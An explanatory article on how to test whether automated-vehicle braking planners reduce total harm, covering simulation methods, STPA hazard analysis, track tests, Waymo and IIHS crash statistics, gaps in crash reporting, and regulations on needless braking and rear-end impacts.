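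The case for planning after an impact is stronger than the case for choosing what to hit, because accidents with more than one harmful event are common and some of the remedies are simple. Braking after the first impact, limiting sideways drift and checking for a trapped person before moving do not require choosing between victims. A developer could add these measures first and wait to add collision-target selection until there is better evidence that it reduces injuries.

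## How can one test whether a planner reduces total harm?

A planner reduces total harm if the injuries it prevents outweigh the injuries it causes. A test has to count both the collisions avoided and the secondary harm to passengers, following traffic and other road users. It should also count needless stops, because each one puts people at risk even though it usually hurts no one.

Few tests come close. The T-junction simulations counted only collisions with the truck, and the 2,000 CommonRoad scenarios used traffic that could not react.

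### Simulating traffic that reacts

An easy way to test a planner is to replay recorded traffic and let the planner drive one of the cars. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the planner does.

In the earlier example, a car travels at 20 m/s with an obstacle 45 m ahead. Suppose two more cars follow at 15 m intervals. The recording had no obstacle, so nobody braked. When engineers add the obstacle, the planner brakes at 4.5 m/s², and in the replay the first follower hits the automated car at 11.6 m/s. A driver who braked as in the earlier example would have stopped in time, but the next car would then have hit that driver's car. *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* calls this a chain collision. The replay misses it because both followers keep their recorded speed and spacing, which also produces the false collision with the automated car.

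Reactive simulators replace the recording with driver models. A common one, the Intelligent Driver Model, sets each car's acceleration at every time step from its speed, the gap ahead and how fast that gap is closing. In its basic form the model has no reaction delay, so its drivers almost never run into the car in front, and a planner that brakes needlessly looks harmless. Tests of PlanT showed that the delay matters a great deal. A useful simulator therefore needs some distracted drivers, and engineers can check their number by testing whether simulated human traffic produces as many rear-end crashes as real traffic does.

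A single run of a test case can miss a fault. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports tests of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in encounters with a right-turning vehicle. Autoware collided in 6 of 216 runs and did not brake in any of those six. In one case, which was run three times, it braked and avoided a collision once but collided the other two times, although the starting time to collision differed by less than a tenth of a second between runs.

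The results also include reaction times and the closest distance between the vehicles. A quick, hard stop scores well on both, so tuning a planner to these measures would not lead it to brake more gently for the sake of a passenger or a driver behind.

### Resimulating real crashes

Engineers can also reconstruct a real crash in simulation and replace one of the drivers with the planner. Waymo did this with fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. In other collision-avoidance tests, Waymo compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict, a higher standard than the average driver.

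Every crash in such a sample ended badly, so strong evasive action was usually right. A planner that braked hard at every shadow could therefore score very well. To detect this flaw, engineers would also have to resimulate the planner's own hard stops with gentler braking. They could then compare the collisions that the hard stops prevented with the rear impacts and falls they caused. NHTSA's review of Cruise's hard braking did not include this comparison. The result would still depend on how realistically the simulated drivers behave.

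### Asking when braking is unsafe

Engineers can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed at MIT, to find dangers before testing. They list the losses they want to prevent and the commands that the software can give. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, or hold it too long or too briefly. The table applies this method to one command, braking at 8 m/s² on a city street.

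| Command | When it is unsafe | Who may be hurt | Test it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given | A plastic bag blows across the lane and a motorcycle is 8 m behind | Motorcyclist | Bag ahead, motorcycle target behind |
| Withheld | The software mistakes a crouching child for a bag | Child | Child dummy in unusual postures |
| Given late | The software waits for a clearer view of a pedestrian | Pedestrian, passenger, driver behind | Vary when the dummy appears |
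| Held too long | The pedestrian has crossed, but the car brakes to a standstill | People in following vehicles | Remove the hazard halfway through the stop |

Engineers cannot fix each row separately, because making the software slower to brake for bags protects the motorcyclist but endangers the child.

The analysis identifies dangers but does not estimate how often they occur, and its results depend on its assumptions. In their 2024 safety verification, Arab and colleagues use a related method that rates each hazard by how severe it is, how often the car is exposed to it and how well the system can control it. They assume that perception and prediction are highly reliable, which would exclude the plastic bag and the kind of error behind the Cruise and Zoox recalls.

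### Checking for false activation on a track

A track test can check whether a car brakes for something harmless. FMVSS 127, the US standard for automatic emergency braking, includes two such tests. In one, the car drives over a steel plate in the road at 80 km/h. In the other, it drives between two parked cars at the same speed. In each test, automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g of deceleration. NHTSA finalised the standard in 2024, but carmakers do not yet have to meet it.

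That limit, about 2.5 m/s², is mild for a belted passenger. In a shuttle it would be too high for standing passengers.

Engineers could recreate the Zoox crashes on a track with a dummy cyclist alongside the car and a motorcycle target approaching from behind. But if the car makes 20 runs without a false stop, its true rate of false stops could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without a false stop. Track tests are therefore better for confirming that engineers have fixed a known fault than for estimating how often a car brakes needlessly on the road.

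### What fleet records show

Crash counts mean little without mileage. According to the *Los Angeles Times* article "L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes" (2026), Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, while the company put more cars on the road.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, IIHS, July 2026) compared crash rates per mile from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the description of each automated-vehicle crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes met or might have met that standard. They then compared Waymo's driverless cars, which had covered about 50 million miles, with human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding motorways.

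| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Crashes with an injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |
| Ran into the vehicle ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | −91% |
| Hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | −40% |

The two rear-end rows cover only two-vehicle crashes. The last row is the most relevant to needless braking but the least certain, because it is based on 13 Waymo crashes. The true Waymo rate could plausibly be from 65% lower than the human rate to 3% higher.

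Waymo's own comparison covers 271 million driverless miles to June 2026 and shows 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. The reduction varies by crash type. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the benchmark rate. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the expected 169. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth in the benchmark.

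This pattern could come from a planner that shifts harm from the front of the car to the rear, or from one that drives well but cannot stop other people from running into it. The rate of front-to-rear crashes also fell, so Waymo's cars are unlikely to have shifted much harm to the rear on balance. Some of the remaining crashes may still follow needless stops, because the average human driver is a low standard for comparison, with the benchmark including people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

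Empty cars also lower the injury figures. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison had nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined crashes of all US operators and found that someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66% for human drivers. The share was 44% among occupied driverless cars, so occupancy explains about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that crashes with an airbag deployment are also down by 82%, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board.

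### Does hard braking lead to more impacts from behind?

The most direct measure would be the number of rear impacts per 1,000 hard stops for both automated cars and human drivers. None of these fleet studies calculates it, so the evidence is indirect.

Early test fleets did worse than human drivers on the simpler measure of rear impacts per mile. Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, found that test cars in California were struck from behind 17.2 times per million miles between 2014 and 2020. The rate for human drivers whose cars carried cameras and sensors was 3.6, or 7.6 in business and industrial areas. The difference from the IIHS result does not prove that the technology improved, because Goodall counted bumps too minor to report to the police, and most of the test cars had safety drivers and older software.

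Goodall's test cars were hit by other vehicles more often when stopped than when moving. He suspected that the cars' choices about where and when to stop mattered more than sudden braking. Later data look similar. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) examined 322 crashes and found that rear-end crashes with a stopped vehicle in front were three times as common as those with a decelerating one. In *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, an analysis for NHTSA, Wiacek (2026) found that 78% of driverless cars hit from behind were stopped and 9% were decelerating. Among those with a safety driver, 17% were decelerating.

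A vehicle recorded as "stopped" in a crash database may have just braked hard. Suppose a robotaxi travelling at 10 m/s brakes at 8 m/s², with a car 10 m behind at the same speed. The robotaxi stops after 1.25 seconds. If the driver behind reacts after 1.2 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², that car hits the robotaxi at 7 m/s, less than half a second after the robotaxi stopped. The database would record the same movement for a car that had waited a minute at a red light.

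Jang uses another indirect measure, the ratio of rear-end crashes in which a car hits another vehicle to those in which it is hit. In the more serious of these crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle 12 times for every 100 times they were hit, while for human drivers the numbers are equal. Jang acknowledges that abrupt braking could lower this ratio by causing more vehicles to hit driverless cars, but sees no sign of it, since the driverless cars were not stationary unusually often. This is weak evidence against abrupt braking, because they were stationary in 52% of these crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. A larger share were therefore still moving, and some may have been braking hard.

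Individual crash reports give more detail. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviews 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind:

- 24 while it was stopped at a stop sign or traffic light
- 13 while it was moving
- 6 while it was giving way to a pedestrian or another vehicle
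- 4 after it had stopped for a passenger
- 1 while it was in a line of stopped cars

One of the 48 crashes killed a motorcyclist, who was thrown into the path of another car. At least two crashes may have followed needless braking. In one, the Waymo had stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed. In a crash outside the 48, a Waymo in Phoenix braked and changed lanes for a dog, and another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo. Other drivers' mistakes appear to have caused most of the 78 crashes, but Waymo wrote the reports, and they do not consistently include how hard its cars had braked.

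### What crash reports miss

In October 2025, a Waymo vehicle that had strayed onto a motorway near the Golden Gate Bridge stopped in the right-hand lane just beyond an entrance ramp. More than two minutes later, an SUV steering round it collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet (4.6 metres). Two people in the truck reported back pain.

Waymo filed a report, but its comparison with human drivers excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. Waymo excludes them because police databases leave out vehicles that nothing touched, so counting such crashes for Waymo alone would be unfair. As a result, neither side of the comparison counts this kind of harm. Wiacek found only 12 reports of crashes without impact among 1,437 involving light vehicles. Such crashes may be rare, or the cars may often drive on without detecting what happened behind them.

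Crash data also omit passengers who are hurt when a car stops in time to avoid a crash, and unlike test drivers, these passengers have no workplace injury records. When there is a crash, NHTSA's order requires companies to report only the worst injury, so a planner that injures both its passenger and the driver behind looks no worse than one that injures only one of them just as severely.

In June 2025, NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reporting autonomous vehicle crashes, bringing it closer to the threshold for human drivers. This makes comparisons with human drivers easier, but the data now omit many minor collisions that could reveal needless braking before it causes a serious injury.

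The wording of reports can also mislead. Jang had a language model classify crashes from the operators' descriptions. Of 26 crashes where the damage showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, the model classified only seven that way. Understanding AI notes that Tesla redacts its descriptions entirely. IIHS told NHTSA in 2026 that the order is the only national reporting requirement for crashes of automated vehicles, so no other federal source can fill the gaps.

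### What the rules require

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping in cars, comes closest to addressing secondary harm. The system must avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another, and must stop the car after a collision it can detect. During a minimum risk manoeuvre, it should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². The system may operate only if the driver is wearing a seat belt. The broader UN rules of June 2026 instead require manufacturers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk.

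The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles prohibits putting the protection of people inside the vehicle ahead of the protection of people outside it. That would rule out the selfish planner in Geisslinger's simulations, but the regulation doesn't specify how to weigh a passenger's fall against a cyclist's injury.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that hold automated vehicles to at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. The government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

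In the US, NHTSA can investigate braking that it considers a safety defect and seek a recall, as it did with Cruise and Zoox. Its reporting order sets no limits on how a car may brake.

None of these texts sets a maximum number of needless stops per mile. A limit would be easy to check, but a manufacturer could meet it by making the car slower to brake for real dangers. Regulators would also have to test how many collisions the car avoids.

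### Measures that would reveal shifted harm

Suppose a developer updates its planner to brake earlier and harder. The table gives invented injury figures per 10 million miles for the old and new software, and lists the data needed to obtain real ones.

| Who is hurt | Old | New | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People ahead of the car | 4.0 | 2.0 | Crash reports |
| People who run into the back of it | 1.5 | 2.6 | Crash reports, with braking in the five seconds before impact |
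| Passengers, in a collision | 1.2 | 1.1 | Crash reports that count every injured person |
| Passengers, without a collision | 0.8 | 1.6 | Cabin sensors, seat belt status, follow-up with passengers after hard stops |
| Others, in crashes without contact | 0.3 | 0.7 | Video from all sides for ten seconds after each manoeuvre |
| **Total** | **7.8** | **8.0** | |

Ordinary crash reports cover only the first three rows, where injuries fall by 15%, so the developer could announce an improvement even though total injuries have risen. Injuries also differ in severity, so the developer should repeat the count for serious injuries alone. The update might still be worthwhile if the injuries prevented ahead of the car were mostly to pedestrians and the added ones were bruises.

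Injuries are too rare to show quickly whether a planner reduces total harm. Over 100 million miles with each version, the second row would amount to about 15 injuries with the old software and 26 with the new. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 12% of the time.

Hard stops are far more common than collisions, so the developer can learn from them sooner. It could record how often the car brakes harder than 4 m/s² per 1,000 miles, how often someone is following within two seconds when it does, and how hard that person then has to brake. It could also resimulate a random sample of the stops to estimate how many prevented a collision. If the new software brakes hard twice as often but prevents no more collisions, the developer can withdraw the update before the extra stops hurt anyone.
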